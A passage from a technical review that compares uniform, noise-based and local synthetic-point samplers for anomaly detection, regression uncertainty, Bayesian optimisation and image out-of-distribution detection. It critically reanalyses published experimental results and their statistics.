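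Being near the data was not enough either. The sampler with small uniform noise shifts each value by at most a tenth of its distance to the edge of the box. With 20 columns, a typical copy is between 0.13 and 0.26 from its original. Detectors could hardly distinguish these points from real ones, so the points were probably too close to the data to be useful for training.

The scaled-noise sampler came second, although many of its copies stay just as close. It divides the noise by a random sum that is sometimes near zero, so the distance a copy moves varies widely. With 20 columns of equal spread, half of the copies move less than about 0.15, but one in ten moves more than about 0.8. This mixture of near and far points may explain the better result. Steinbuss and Böhm did not vary the distance for either sampler, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

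The training scores in the table also combine two tests with equal weight. The first used genuine outliers, and the average score over all samplers was 0.21. The second used the median result across all 11 kinds of artificial outliers, and the average was 0.38. A sampler could therefore rank high partly because it prepares a detector for other artificial points, and the ranking on genuine outliers alone could differ.

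The best sampler also depended on the dataset. Steinbuss and Böhm measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explained, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The value was 0.54 for the sampler and 0.45 for the interaction between sampler and dataset, so they advise against always choosing the sampler that performed best overall.

### The effect of more columns

Uniform sampling did worse on datasets with more columns. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which compares pairs of results from datasets of different width. It is the share of pairs in which the wider dataset scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. Uniform sampling's correlation was −0.28, which means the wider dataset scored lower in about 64 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties. For the fitted Gaussian and the local spheres, the pairs were split almost evenly. All the samplers were tested on the same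 16 datasets, so the difference between them can't arise simply because wide datasets are harder.

The boundary-shift method starts from training points, yet its correlation was −0.23. A possible reason is the rule it uses to find the edge of the data. For each point, it adds up the directions from the nearest neighbours to that point. If at least 90 per cent of these directions lie within a right angle of their sum, the point counts as an edge point. With many independent columns, the cosine between any two of these directions is near 0.5, so almost every point passes, including those in the middle of the data.

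The correlations are weaker evidence about dimension than they appear, because the number of columns changes only when the dataset does. Ionosphere, a radar dataset with 32 columns, had the second-highest average score, at 0.48, while a heart disease dataset with 13 columns averaged 0.15. Only one dataset had more than 57 columns. Steinbuss and Böhm left out two wider ones, with 259 and 1,555 columns, to limit running time. They report very small p-values for the correlations, but their calculation treats every repeat as separate evidence. If each dataset contributed a single score, a correlation of −0.28 would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

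The number of synthetic points was also low for uniform sampling. In the earlier cube example, 700 uniform draws put about four points in the boundary region at $d = 10$ and 0.025 at $d = 20$. With 60 times as many draws, there would be about 210 and 1.5. More draws might therefore have helped considerably on datasets with around ten columns. In the experiment, datasets with more records also had more synthetic points, from fewer than 60 up to 700. Scores rose with the number of records for the fitted Gaussian but not for the uniform box.

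The ranking of samplers may not carry over to neural networks. The score of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel returns to a constant far from all its training points, while a ReLU network continues to extrapolate there. The experiment also left out generative adversarial networks because they take so long to train.

### Why uniform points flatter a detector

Steinbuss and Böhm also tested the detectors on each kind of synthetic point. Averaged over all the ways of training, the detectors' Matthews correlation was 0.65 on uniform points and 0.21 on genuine outliers. A uniform point is usually so far from the data that even a badly placed border excludes it. The two tests also had different proportions of outliers, which affects the Matthews correlation, but this can't explain most of the gap. The detectors scored only 0.29 on points from the local spheres, which supplied as many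 test outliers as the uniform box.

Testing on uniform outliers can also favour the wrong detector. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, tested several unsupervised detectors on real outliers and on three artificial kinds. Every detector did better on uniform outliers than on real ones. The detector that compares the density around a point with the density around its five nearest neighbours came last on uniform outliers but first on subtler outliers placed near clusters. A user who tested only on uniform outliers would therefore have rejected the best detector for the subtler ones.

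### A random forest reverses the order

The benchmark study also has a result that favours training on uniform points. Steinbuss and Böhm trained a random forest to separate normal records from outliers, then replaced the genuine outliers in the training data with synthetic ones. They always tested the forest on real records it had not seen. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which, like the Matthews correlation, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

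They tried three kinds of synthetic outlier:

- uniform points from a box 10 per cent larger than the data's range
- points from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the normal records, with its variances multiplied by five
- points with realistic values in each column but no dependence between columns.

All three lowered the score considerably, but uniform points lowered it least. The third kind closely resembles the shuffled columns that did clearly better than uniform points in the survey, so the two studies rank almost the same pair of samplers in opposite orders. They used different classifiers, and only the benchmark study based its training comparison entirely on genuine outliers. Either difference could explain the reversal.

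Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that uniform points help by turning the forest into a well-calibrated detector of low density, as in the argument by Steinwart and colleagues. The points did not help by resembling real outliers. When Steinbuss and Böhm fitted distributions directly to the genuine outliers, the uniform distribution fitted poorly, while the other two models reduced the forest's accuracy only slightly.

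The benchmark study makes no claim about how this result changes with dimension. It used 19 datasets and left out two wide ones, with 53 and 166 columns, again to save time. It therefore establishes the advantage of uniform points only for narrower tables.

### Sipple's results in up to 36 dimensions

Sipple used many more uniformly sampled points, 30 to 60 for each real one. He trained a neural network and a random forest on six datasets with 4 to 36 columns, and compared them with four detectors that use no synthetic points. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal record.

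The clearest success was on data from climate-control devices, with seven columns. An anomaly in this data is a room temperature outside the range between the heating and cooling settings, so it depends on several columns together. The forest scored 95 per cent and the network 93, against 80 for the best of the other detectors. On a forest-cover dataset with ten columns, one of the other detectors won by 93 to 86. On satellite data with 36 columns, the network scored 73 and the best of the other detectors 71.

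He also made artificial datasets with 4, 8, 16 and 32 columns, and both his detectors outperformed the other four on all of them. Replacing a quarter of the columns with noise lowered their scores by less than 4 per cent. These are good results for a moderate number of dimensions, but none of the comparisons included a local sampler.

Sipple proves that uniform points are rarely mislabelled in high dimensions, but the proof does not show whether any of them reach the boundary region. He also observes that the number of synthetic points needed per real point does not appear to grow exponentially with dimension. He chose ratios of 30 for a dataset with nine columns and 60 for the satellite data, which supports the observation within that range.

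However, such ratios can't maintain coverage. On the satellite data, a ratio of 60 gives about 309,000 uniform points. In the cube example at $d = 36$, the expected number of these landing in the boundary region would be 0.003. Real data are not a cube, but such a low number suggests that the network generalised from distant points, or that many of the anomalies were themselves far from the normal data.

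### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*LLM as an Algorithmist* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) added synthetic points to five existing anomaly detectors on 36 datasets. It trained a classifier to separate real from synthetic points and added the classifier's score to the original detector's score. There were only a tenth as many synthetic points as training records. The paper compared samplers on three of the detectors. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most anomalies with few false alarms.

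| Detector | Alone | With Gaussian noise | With random points from the extended range | With a sampler designed for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DRL | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Random points from the whole range did better than noisy copies with all three detectors, although the survey's scaled noise and local spheres would suggest the opposite. But both methods made DRL, the strongest detector, worse. These results are averages, and some changes on individual datasets were very large. On a dataset of handwritten digits, DRL's score fell from 0.94 to 0.26 with random points and to 0.07 with noise. On a dataset of spoken vowels, it rose from 0.45 to 0.82 with random points and to 0.85 with noise.

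A language model wrote the samplers in the last column. Ye and colleagues gave it a description of each detector and asked for code that generates anomalies the detector would miss. The code typically starts from real records that the detector scores as slightly unusual and moves them outwards. When they asked for samplers that start from randomly chosen records instead, the isolation forest's score fell to 0.48, well below its score without synthetic points. The starting points of a local sampler can therefore determine whether it helps. Each request produced new code, though, so the starting points may not have been the only difference.

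*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied training data that already include one known type of anomaly. A network trained only on these data learns to separate normal records from the known type, but the data don't determine its output elsewhere. Adding uniformly sampled points to the training data improved detection for 19 of 24 unknown types of anomaly. Many of these came from images and text that other networks had converted into tables with 1,024 and 384 columns.

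On a dataset of network attacks, adding very few uniform points was enough to improve detection of denial-of-service attacks, which were absent from training. The area under the precision-recall curve for these attacks was 0.35 without uniform points, 0.74 with one for every thousand real training points, and 0.79 with equal numbers. With 20 times as many uniform points as real ones, it fell slightly to 0.76, while the score for the known type of attack fell to 0.30, from 0.61 without uniform points. The smallest set probably helped by changing how the network extrapolated into regions without training data, since it had too few points to cover the input space.

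Lau and colleagues also prove that the excess error shrinks as the samples grow, but the guaranteed rate is much slower in high dimensions. For one typical choice of the smoothness and noise conditions, the bound is proportional to $n^{-2/(d+3)}$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the size of the smallest of the three samples (normal, known anomalous and uniform). Halving the bound takes about 90 times as many samples at $d = 10$ and about $10^{58}$ times as many at $d = 384$. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results on text and images.

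They combined uniform and local sampling but did not compare the two directly. DROCC, one of the methods they tested, already trains on synthetic anomalies found by adversarial search. Adding uniform points improved it on 19 of the 24 unknown types and made no difference on three. This is direct evidence that uniform points can help even when a method already uses a more targeted sampler.

The results for noise vary. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data Using Noise Evaluation* (2024) reports that its detector was robust to the type of noise when the standard deviation stayed the same. *Enhancing Tabular Anomaly Detection via Pseudo-Label-Guided Generation* (2026) reports that adding noise to suspected anomalies performed respectably overall but badly on certain datasets.

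Some newer methods use several samplers. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) combines noise, hidden columns, points between clusters and points beyond the edge of the data. It makes the last kind by extending the line from one real record $x_a$ through another, $x_b$, to $x_b + \alpha(x_b - x_a)$, with $\alpha \ge 0$. This moves the point in a direction in which real records differ, whereas independent noise mostly moves points off the data manifold. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) pretrains a detector on many artificial datasets with several types of anomaly. It uses uniform points from a slightly enlarged box for only one type, which it calls global anomalies.

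## Experiments with regression models: uniform and local points compared

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price, and can state its uncertainty as a standard deviation. Researchers usually score the two together with the negative log-likelihood. If the model predicts a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true value is $y$, the score is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

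averaged over the test points. Lower is better. A prediction that misses by 1 scores 1.4 if $\sigma = 1$, 2.5 if $\sigma = 5$ and 11.8 if $\sigma = 0.2$, so overconfidence costs far more than caution. The score also improves when $\mu$ becomes more accurate, so a better score doesn't always mean better uncertainty.

Jain et al. and Heiss et al. trained on uniform points, while Hafner et al. and Segonne et al. trained on local ones. None of the four groups trained the same model on both kinds, so the evidence for each sampler comes mostly from comparisons with models that didn't use it.

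### Uniform points on DNA, faces and tables

Jain and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on 38 datasets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to every eight-letter DNA sequence. There are about 32,000 such sequences, counting a sequence and its counterpart on the opposite strand as one. The ensembles were trained on only 300 sequences and tested on the strongest-binding tenth of all sequences, which were absent from training. Adding the variance penalty at uniform points lowered the negative log-likelihood on this tenth from 0.7485 to 0.7153, with an improvement for 26 of the 38 proteins. This is a modest gain, equivalent to about 3 per cent more probability density on a typical right answer.

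This was an easy case for uniform sampling. Although the network receives each sequence as 32 zeros and ones, four per letter, there are only about 32,000 possible inputs, and about one uniform draw in ten lands in the test region. With one uniformly drawn sequence per training sequence, 110 passes through the data would reach about 63 per cent of all possible inputs. In another test, the unfamiliar sequences were those with at least seven of their eight letters G or C, about 3.5 per cent of the total. The score improved from −0.6938 to −0.7007, but for only 20 of the 38 proteins.

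The space of photographs is much harder to cover. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles to predict age from 2,000 photographs of men and held out the oldest tenth of the people. Uniform points lowered the negative log-likelihood on this group from 1.310 to 1.129 and slightly improved the score on familiar ages. A uniformly sampled image looks like static, so none of these images would have resembled an old man's face.

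Their remaining test used nine tables with 4 to 16 columns, from which they held out the 5 per cent of records with the highest target values. Uniform points improved on the plain ensemble in six of the nine. The comparison below includes several other ways of training the ensemble. The ranks, computed from the published scores and averaged over the nine tables, run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Training of the ensemble | DNA, strongest binders | DNA, rich in G and C | Faces, oldest people | Average rank on nine tables |
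|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7485 | −0.6938 | 1.310 | 5.0 |
| With slightly shifted inputs that raise the loss (adversarial training) | 0.7438 | −0.7010 | 1.235 | 3.9 |
| Negative-correlation penalty at training points | 0.7358 | −0.6805 | 1.173 | 4.0 |
| Variance penalty at training points | 0.7326 | −0.6948 | 1.263 | 3.6 |
| Variance penalty at uniform points | 0.7153 | −0.7007 | 1.129 | 4.2 |
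| Same, with distant points weighted more | 0.7225 | −0.6959 | 1.185 | 3.7 |
| Same, with each point moved one step towards low variance | not tested | not tested | 1.155 | 3.6 |

### Coverage or general regularisation

The face result raises the question of why uniform points helped at all. They may have trained the ensemble to disagree in unfamiliar regions, or any pressure towards disagreement may have helped, wherever Jain and colleagues applied it. The two penalties at training points test the second explanation because they use no synthetic points.

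On the photographs, the negative-correlation penalty reached 1.173, which is about three quarters of the gain from uniform points. The variance penalty at training points achieved only about a quarter. This is strange, because the two penalties are almost the same. As Jain and colleagues write it, the negative-correlation penalty for $M$ members with predictions $\mu_m$ and average $\bar\mu$ is

$$\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)\sum_{m'\neq m}(\mu_{m'}-\bar\mu) \;=\; -\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

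The deviations from the average sum to zero, so the inner sum is $-(\mu_m-\bar\mu)$ and the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is $-M$ times the variance. Lowering this penalty therefore raises the variance at the training points, which is weighted by a factor of four in an ensemble of four.

Two versions of the same penalty, with different weights, differed by 0.089 on the face photographs, and the better one was only 0.044 worse than uniform points. With 20 runs per method, the standard error of that 0.044 difference is about 0.06 if we treat the runs as independent, though Jain and colleagues, who use paired tests, report the difference as significant. The gain over the plain ensemble is 0.181, or 2.7 standard errors, and is less likely to be due to chance. Uniform points therefore probably helped on faces, but most of that improvement was possible without them.

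The evidence for uniform points is stronger on DNA, where they could cover the input space. Penalties at training points alone achieved 38 to 48 per cent of the gain on the strongest binders, and adding uniform points produced the rest.

The results are too noisy to show whether uniform points are better. The largest gain from uniform points was on Boston house prices, where the score fell from 1.591 to 0.568, but the two near-identical penalties scored 1.821 and 0.923 on the same data. The negative-correlation penalty beat uniform points on five of the nine tables. Jain and colleagues nevertheless obtain a combined p-value of 0.034 in favour of uniform points, because their way of combining tests lets a few clear wins outweigh several losses. The number of columns doesn't explain the results. Uniform points beat the plain ensemble on the two widest tables, with 13 and 16 columns, and lost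 to it on the narrowest, with four.

All of these tests except the one on G and C also define "unfamiliar" by the answer, such as a high price or an old age, rather than by the input. An expensive house can have ordinary values in most columns. Many test inputs may therefore lie close to the training data, where a penalty at training points can affect the model's predictions.

The choice of penalty weight may account for some of the noise. Jain and colleagues chose it by the likelihood on held-out familiar data. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, object that such data contain no information about uncertainty elsewhere. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example from Jain and colleagues' paper, on which four methods gave almost the same uncertainty near the data and very different uncertainty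 away from it. Whether a weight chosen this way suits the unfamiliar inputs could therefore depend largely on chance.

### Random functions in up to 20 dimensions

Heiss and colleagues tested their network on random functions, generating 200 for each number of dimensions $d$ by giving random weights to a large network. From each function they took $8d$ training points and $100d$ test points, all without noise. Their network also trained on $100d$ uniform points. They rescaled each method's error bars by a single factor for each $d$, chosen to give the best average score. The table shows the negative log-likelihood without its constant term.

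| $d$ | Network trained on uniform points | Gaussian process | Plain ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Constant error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.65 | −1.08 | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.86 |
| 2 | −1.16 | −0.52 | −0.77 | −0.33 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The network trained on uniform points performed best in one, two and five dimensions. The last column shows a deliberately trivial method that gives all of that network's predictions the same error bar. The network's learned uncertainty scores better than this constant by 0.79 in one dimension but by only 0.04 in five, and the constant scores better in 10 and 20 dimensions.

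Heiss and colleagues conclude that the test does not work in 10 or more dimensions, and they leave those results out of the main paper. Both the training and the test points were drawn uniformly from the box. In 20 dimensions, practically no test point is close to any of the 160 training points, so all of them should get about the same high uncertainty, and a constant estimate is nearly correct. The design also favours uniform sampling in low dimensions, because the synthetic points had exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They would not match the inputs from faulty sensors or a new hospital in this way.

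They therefore ran a second version with data near a five-dimensional plane. The training and test points came from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.15 in five directions and 0.001 in the others, while the synthetic points still came from the whole box $[-1,1]^d$. In 10 dimensions their network scored −1.36, against −1.31 for the Gaussian process, −1.25 for the constant and −1.14 for the ensemble. In 20 dimensions it scored −1.70, against −1.72 for the Gaussian process, −1.68 for the constant and −1.53 for the ensemble.

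Uniform points succeeded here even though almost none of them fell near the data. At $d = 20$, a uniform draw is typically 2.2 units from the plane, compared with 0.12 for a data point. The network still learned useful differences in uncertainty, although its lead over the constant fell from 0.11 to 0.02 between 10 and 20 dimensions. The loss of Heiss and colleagues also pulls the uncertainty to zero at the training points, which probably explains much of this success. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so the experiment measures uncertainty between known points on the plane and does not test inputs away from it.

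The results on less specialised problems were closer. On ten hand-picked functions in one dimension, the network scored −1.76 and a plain ensemble −1.75. On nine public tabular datasets, the network scored better than published ensemble results on three, worse on four and the same on two. Heiss and colleagues did not design the method for noisy measurements, which these datasets contain.

### When an optimiser chooses the inputs

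Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the highest output when only a few evaluations are feasible. After each evaluation the model is refitted, and the next input is usually the one with the highest optimistic estimate, $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, where the constant $\beta$ sets the weight on uncertainty. If the model is overconfident, the search stays near inputs already evaluated. Bayesian optimisation therefore tests the uncertainty estimates more severely than a random test set does.

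Jain and colleagues searched for strongly binding DNA sequences, starting from 200 weaker binders and testing ten new sequences in each of 30 rounds. The ensemble that used uniform points ended closer to the best sequence than a plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins, and closer than an ensemble with the negative-correlation penalty for 20. Compared with the variance penalty at training points, it did better for 19 proteins, worse for 17 and the same for two, so again much of the benefit did not depend on uniform points.

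Heiss and colleagues searched for the maximum of five functions in each of 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, with 72 evaluations per search. They measured regret, the gap between the best value found and the true maximum, as a share of that maximum.

| Dimensions | Network trained on uniform points | Plain ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Gaussian process, better of two versions | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
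| 5 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.115 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.280 |

Heiss and colleagues' network did best in 5 and 20 dimensions, though only narrowly in 20, and came second to Monte Carlo dropout in 10. These are good results in a space that neither 72 points nor any feasible number of uniform draws can cover. They explain that a constant error bar would not work because the search returns to the neighbourhood of points it has already evaluated, so the uncertainty has to be low at those points and rise around them. A separate term in their loss keeps it low at the evaluated points. They did not repeat the search with another sampler or without the synthetic points, so how much uniform sampling contributed is unknown.

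Bayesian optimisation also forgives mistakes. If the model is wrongly optimistic about an input, the search evaluates it, and the true value corrects the model. A robot that acts on its model's first choice gets no such correction. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) describe this situation in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*. They train a network to assign an energy $E(o,a)$ to each pair of an observation $o$ and an action $a$, with low energy for actions that a human demonstrator took. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. For each demonstrated action $a$ they draw invented actions $\tilde a_j$ uniformly from the box of possible actions, and minimise

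$$-\ln\frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{e^{-E(o,a)}+\sum_j e^{-E(o,\tilde a_j)}} .$$

The invented actions represent wrong choices rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the sampling problem is the same. Suppose the network gives a low energy to a useless action far from any training example. Random test actions would rarely reveal the mistake, but the robot searches specifically for low-energy actions, and a single mistake of this kind can ruin its behaviour.

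Uniform sampling worked well for Florence and colleagues with up to five action dimensions. Above that, they used other methods. One samples the action one coordinate at a time. Another uses the gradient of the energy, plus some noise, to move the invented actions towards low energy, so that training raises the energy where the network had wrongly made it low.

A rough count shows why five dimensions is a plausible limit. If we rescale the action box to the unit box and draw 10,000 actions, the expected number within 0.1 of a given action in every coordinate is about 400 in two dimensions, 3 in five dimensions and 0.001 in ten dimensions. The robot's search also relied on random draws, so the change of method reflects a failure to find good actions as well as bad ones. Only the action is sampled, so the observations can be camera images with thousands of pixels without adding to the difficulty.

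Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea in a variant that moves each uniform point one step towards low variance. It narrowly had the best average rank on the nine tables but did slightly worse than unmoved points on the photographs.

### Noisy copies and active learning

Hafner and colleagues tested noisy copies of the training inputs mainly in active learning, where the model chooses which examples people should label next. They pick an example $x$ with a probability proportional to

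$$\left(1+\frac{v(x)}{s^2(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $v$ is the model's epistemic variance and $s^2$ its estimate of the noise. A model that is wrongly certain about a region rarely asks for labels there and so doesn't find out.

On the noisy sine wave described earlier, Hafner and colleagues started the models with ten labels, let them select more from the same two bands, and tested them on all unseen points. A plain network and an ordinary Bayesian network both overfitted the first few labels. The versions trained with noisy copies improved steadily as labels were added.

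The larger task was to predict flight delays from eight inputs. The models again began with ten labels and could choose from 700,000 flights. The test set held 100,000 later flights. The Bayesian network fitted the labelled flights about equally well with and without noisy copies, but the copies gave it a much better likelihood on the later flights and a lower prediction error. They lowered the error at every noise variance from 0.1 to 1.0, and also gave the best likelihood at variances below 0.6.

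When Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights, the advantage disappeared. The negative log-likelihood was 4.38 with and without noisy copies, and the typical error was 24.71 minutes with them and 24.59 without. Both versions beat the best earlier likelihood score, 4.89, so that improvement can't be due to the noise. Hafner and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when the training set is large and resembles the test set.

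These experiments show that local points help when labels are few. They provide little evidence on whether to choose local or uniform points in high dimensions, because eight inputs are not many. In the earlier example with a central data cube, about 12,900 of a million uniform draws would land in the boundary region at $d = 8$.

### Density descent on 12 tables

Segonne and colleagues used wider data, with 12 public datasets of 4 to 81 columns. They tested each dataset once with an ordinary random test set and once with a gap in the training data. To make the gap, they sorted the records by one column and moved the middle third to the test set, repeating this for each column in turn. The gap variants resemble the one-dimensional example with two stretches of data, but in more dimensions.

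Their method had the best average variational bound on 21 of the 24 variants and the best average on 2 of the 24 by another score. The bound is the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty for departing from the prior over noise levels. Only three of the nine methods compared have such a bound. All three are versions of the same model, and the version without a prior never won. The synthetic points also train the model towards the prior used in the bound, so the 21 wins mean that adding these points usually improved the quantity they were meant to improve.

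Counting wins also hides one very large loss, on the yacht dataset, which has 308 records and six columns. The bound fell from 1.04 without synthetic points to −17.6 with them, while the ordinary log-likelihood fell only from 1.33 to 0.90 (higher is better for both).

The local points' 2 wins out of 24 are for predictive log-likelihood, on which all nine methods compete. Bayes by backprop, a Bayesian neural network that learns a distribution over its weights, won the most, with 11. Eight of those wins came from four datasets on which its results are hard to believe. On the two wine datasets, where the target is a quality rating by human tasters, the other methods that use no noisy copies had errors of about 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations, while Bayes by backprop had an error of 0.01. Something probably went wrong in that comparison. Without the four datasets, the local points still win only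 2 of the remaining 16 variants.

Comparing the same model with and without synthetic points is more informative. On the ordinary test sets, the points lowered the log-likelihood on eight of the 12 datasets and raised it on three. On the variants with gaps, they raised it on seven and lowered it on four. Slightly worse results on familiar data and more frequent improvements on the rest are roughly what one would hope for from training on unfamiliar inputs. But most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

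The widest dataset, on superconductors, has 81 columns. On out-of-distribution inputs, the synthetic points reduced the distance between the model's distribution over noise levels and the prior from 0.81 to 0.10. The log-likelihood fell slightly, from −0.35 to −0.38, on the ordinary test set and stayed at −1.28 on the variant with gaps. Local points can therefore still control the uncertainty output with 81 inputs, at least as Segonne and colleagues measure it, but they did not make the predictions more useful.

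#### How much the position of local points mattered

The doubt about coverage applies to local points too. Segonne and colleagues also ran their method with zero descent steps, so each synthetic point stayed where it was drawn from the estimated data density. On nine of the 12 ordinary datasets, this changed the bound by less than 0.05. Descent improved the bound by about 0.2 on the two wine datasets and by 4.2 on the yacht data, though the yacht bound was very poor without it. The unmoved points did better than no synthetic points on ten of the 12 datasets. Most of the improvement in the bound therefore came from training towards the prior at extra points near the data, and only a little from moving those points outwards.

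The position of the points had some effect. Replacing them with Gaussian noise around the training inputs gave a worse bound on eight datasets, often by a wide margin, and a better one on the other four, including both wine datasets.

Segonne and colleagues also report that noise contrastive priors, the method of Hafner and colleagues, harmed the mean predictions. Compared with Bayes by backprop, the noisy copies raised the prediction error on 15 of the 18 variants with results for both methods, and on seven of the ten that remain without the four suspicious datasets. On the ordinary test sets, the error rose substantially for robot-arm data, from 0.29 to 0.40, and slightly for protein structures, from 0.73 to 0.76. The noisy copies did not always raise the error. On flight delays, Hafner and colleagues found an increase of half a per cent with all the data and a decrease in active learning.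 The two-stage training of Segonne and colleagues avoids the harm to the mean predictions.

In their tests on image models, reconstructions sampled from the model were closer to the original images on all three datasets. The likelihood improved on clothing but worsened on house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, which they attribute to using one prior for every pixel and colour. Their model also uses a different output distribution from the comparison model, so the synthetic points may not account for all of these differences.

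### Priors over functions and the choice of context points

The same sampling problem also arises in Bayesian statistics. A prior over a network's weights is hard to choose because nobody knows what a given weight should be. A function-space prior instead describes the predictions directly, for example as smooth curves that become uncertain away from the data. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this approach increasingly popular.

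A computer can't compare a network with a prior at infinitely many inputs, so it compares them at a finite set of inputs called context points. These are synthetic points, and someone has to choose where to put them. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, recommends using a small set during training and drawing a fresh random one as training proceeds. The set should be small because each training step solves a system of equations with one unknown per context point, and the computation generally grows with the cube of the number of points. After training, computing the final uncertainty requires a large set that spans the whole region where the model will make predictions.

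The reason it gives is that the prior regularises the network only at the context points. Hafner and colleagues instead expect uncertainty learned near the data to spread outwards by itself. If the advice is right, sampling from a high-dimensional box won't work, because no feasible set of points can cover it. A user would have to know the region of future inputs well enough to sample from it.

High dimensions also make it harder to choose a good prior. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) uses Gaussian-process priors and reports good results on scientific data, in Bayesian optimisation and even on images. But it concludes that it is unclear how to find good function-space priors in high-dimensional spaces, where explicit prior knowledge is difficult to state.

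Uniform context points add to the difficulty because they are all about the same distance apart. A common Gaussian-process prior sets the correlation between the outputs at two inputs to $e^{-D/(2\ell^2)}$, where $D$ is their squared distance and $\ell$ is a chosen length. For two uniformly sampled images with 784 pixels, $D$ is about 131, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If $\ell = 1$, the correlation is about $10^{-28}$, so the images are practically unrelated under the prior. If $\ell = 9.7$, the correlation is close to 0.5 for practically all pairs. No value of $\ell$ makes some uniform images clearly more related than others.

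*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the data. It treats the distribution that produced the data as unknown and starts from a guess $F_0$, the base measure, which sets the domain and the support. After $n$ observations, the expected distribution under a Dirichlet process is

$$\frac{\alpha F_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{z_i}}{\alpha+n},$$

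where $\delta_{z_i}$ puts all its weight on the observation $z_i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the guess, measured in observations. With $\alpha = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, about 1 per cent of the weight belongs to $F_0$. The paper argues that this preserves uncertainty wherever there are no data yet, including the gaps between clusters, where common Bayesian networks are often too certain. But $F_0$ plays the part of the sampling distribution $q$. If it is uniform over a large box, its 1 per cent goes almost entirely to places far from the data.

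Two other approaches do not generate artificial inputs. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* learns the prior from other datasets. Its "context" consists of real observations, so it needs enough related data to learn from. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that neither uniform points nor points near the training data prepare a model for every unfamiliar input, and they spread out the network's weights instead. They minimise the average training loss minus a multiple of the entropy of the weight distribution, a measure of how widely it is spread. The weights can then vary most where they hardly affect the training loss, especially those attached to units that are nearly inactive on the training data. When an unfamiliar input activates such a unit, the predictions of the sampled networks differ. The method ranked among the top three in every configuration of a benchmark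 with more than thirty competing methods.

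## Experiments with image classifiers: noise, real images and feature space

Research on unfamiliar images mostly uses the kind of test Lee and colleagues ran. Researchers train a network to classify one image set, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, then test how well a score computed from its output separates new images of that kind from another set, such as the house numbers. The simplest score is the highest class probability, which should be low for an unfamiliar image.

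Two measures summarise the result. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the ranking probability that Sipple used for anomalies, so guessing gives 50 per cent. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall, usually means the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. With 10,000 images of each kind and an FPR95 of 30 per cent, the detector wrongly rejects 500 familiar images and wrongly accepts 3,000 unfamiliar ones. Some papers instead report the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Lower is better under both definitions, but figures based on different definitions are not comparable.

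A classifier can have a fairly good AUROC but a poor FPR95. One dog-breed classifier in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* had an AUROC of 88 per cent but an FPR95 of 80 per cent, meaning that it accepted 80 per cent of the pictures of unfamiliar breeds.

### Training on noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the highest class probability on them. Half of these noise images began as uniform draws and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. They then blurred all the noise images, so that neighbouring pixels had similar brightness, as in a photograph, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

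An adversarial version of the method trains the network on altered noise images. For each noise image, a 40-step search changes every pixel value by up to 0.3 to make the classifier as confident as possible. The search can move a CIFAR-10 image by 16.6, about three quarters of the typical distance between two uniform draws, but the altered images still did not resemble real ones.

The table shows the FPR95, in per cent, for two classifiers, each trained without noise, with random noise and with adversarial noise.

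| Test images | House numbers: no noise | Random | Adversarial | CIFAR-10: no noise | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| House numbers | – | – | – | 78.3 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
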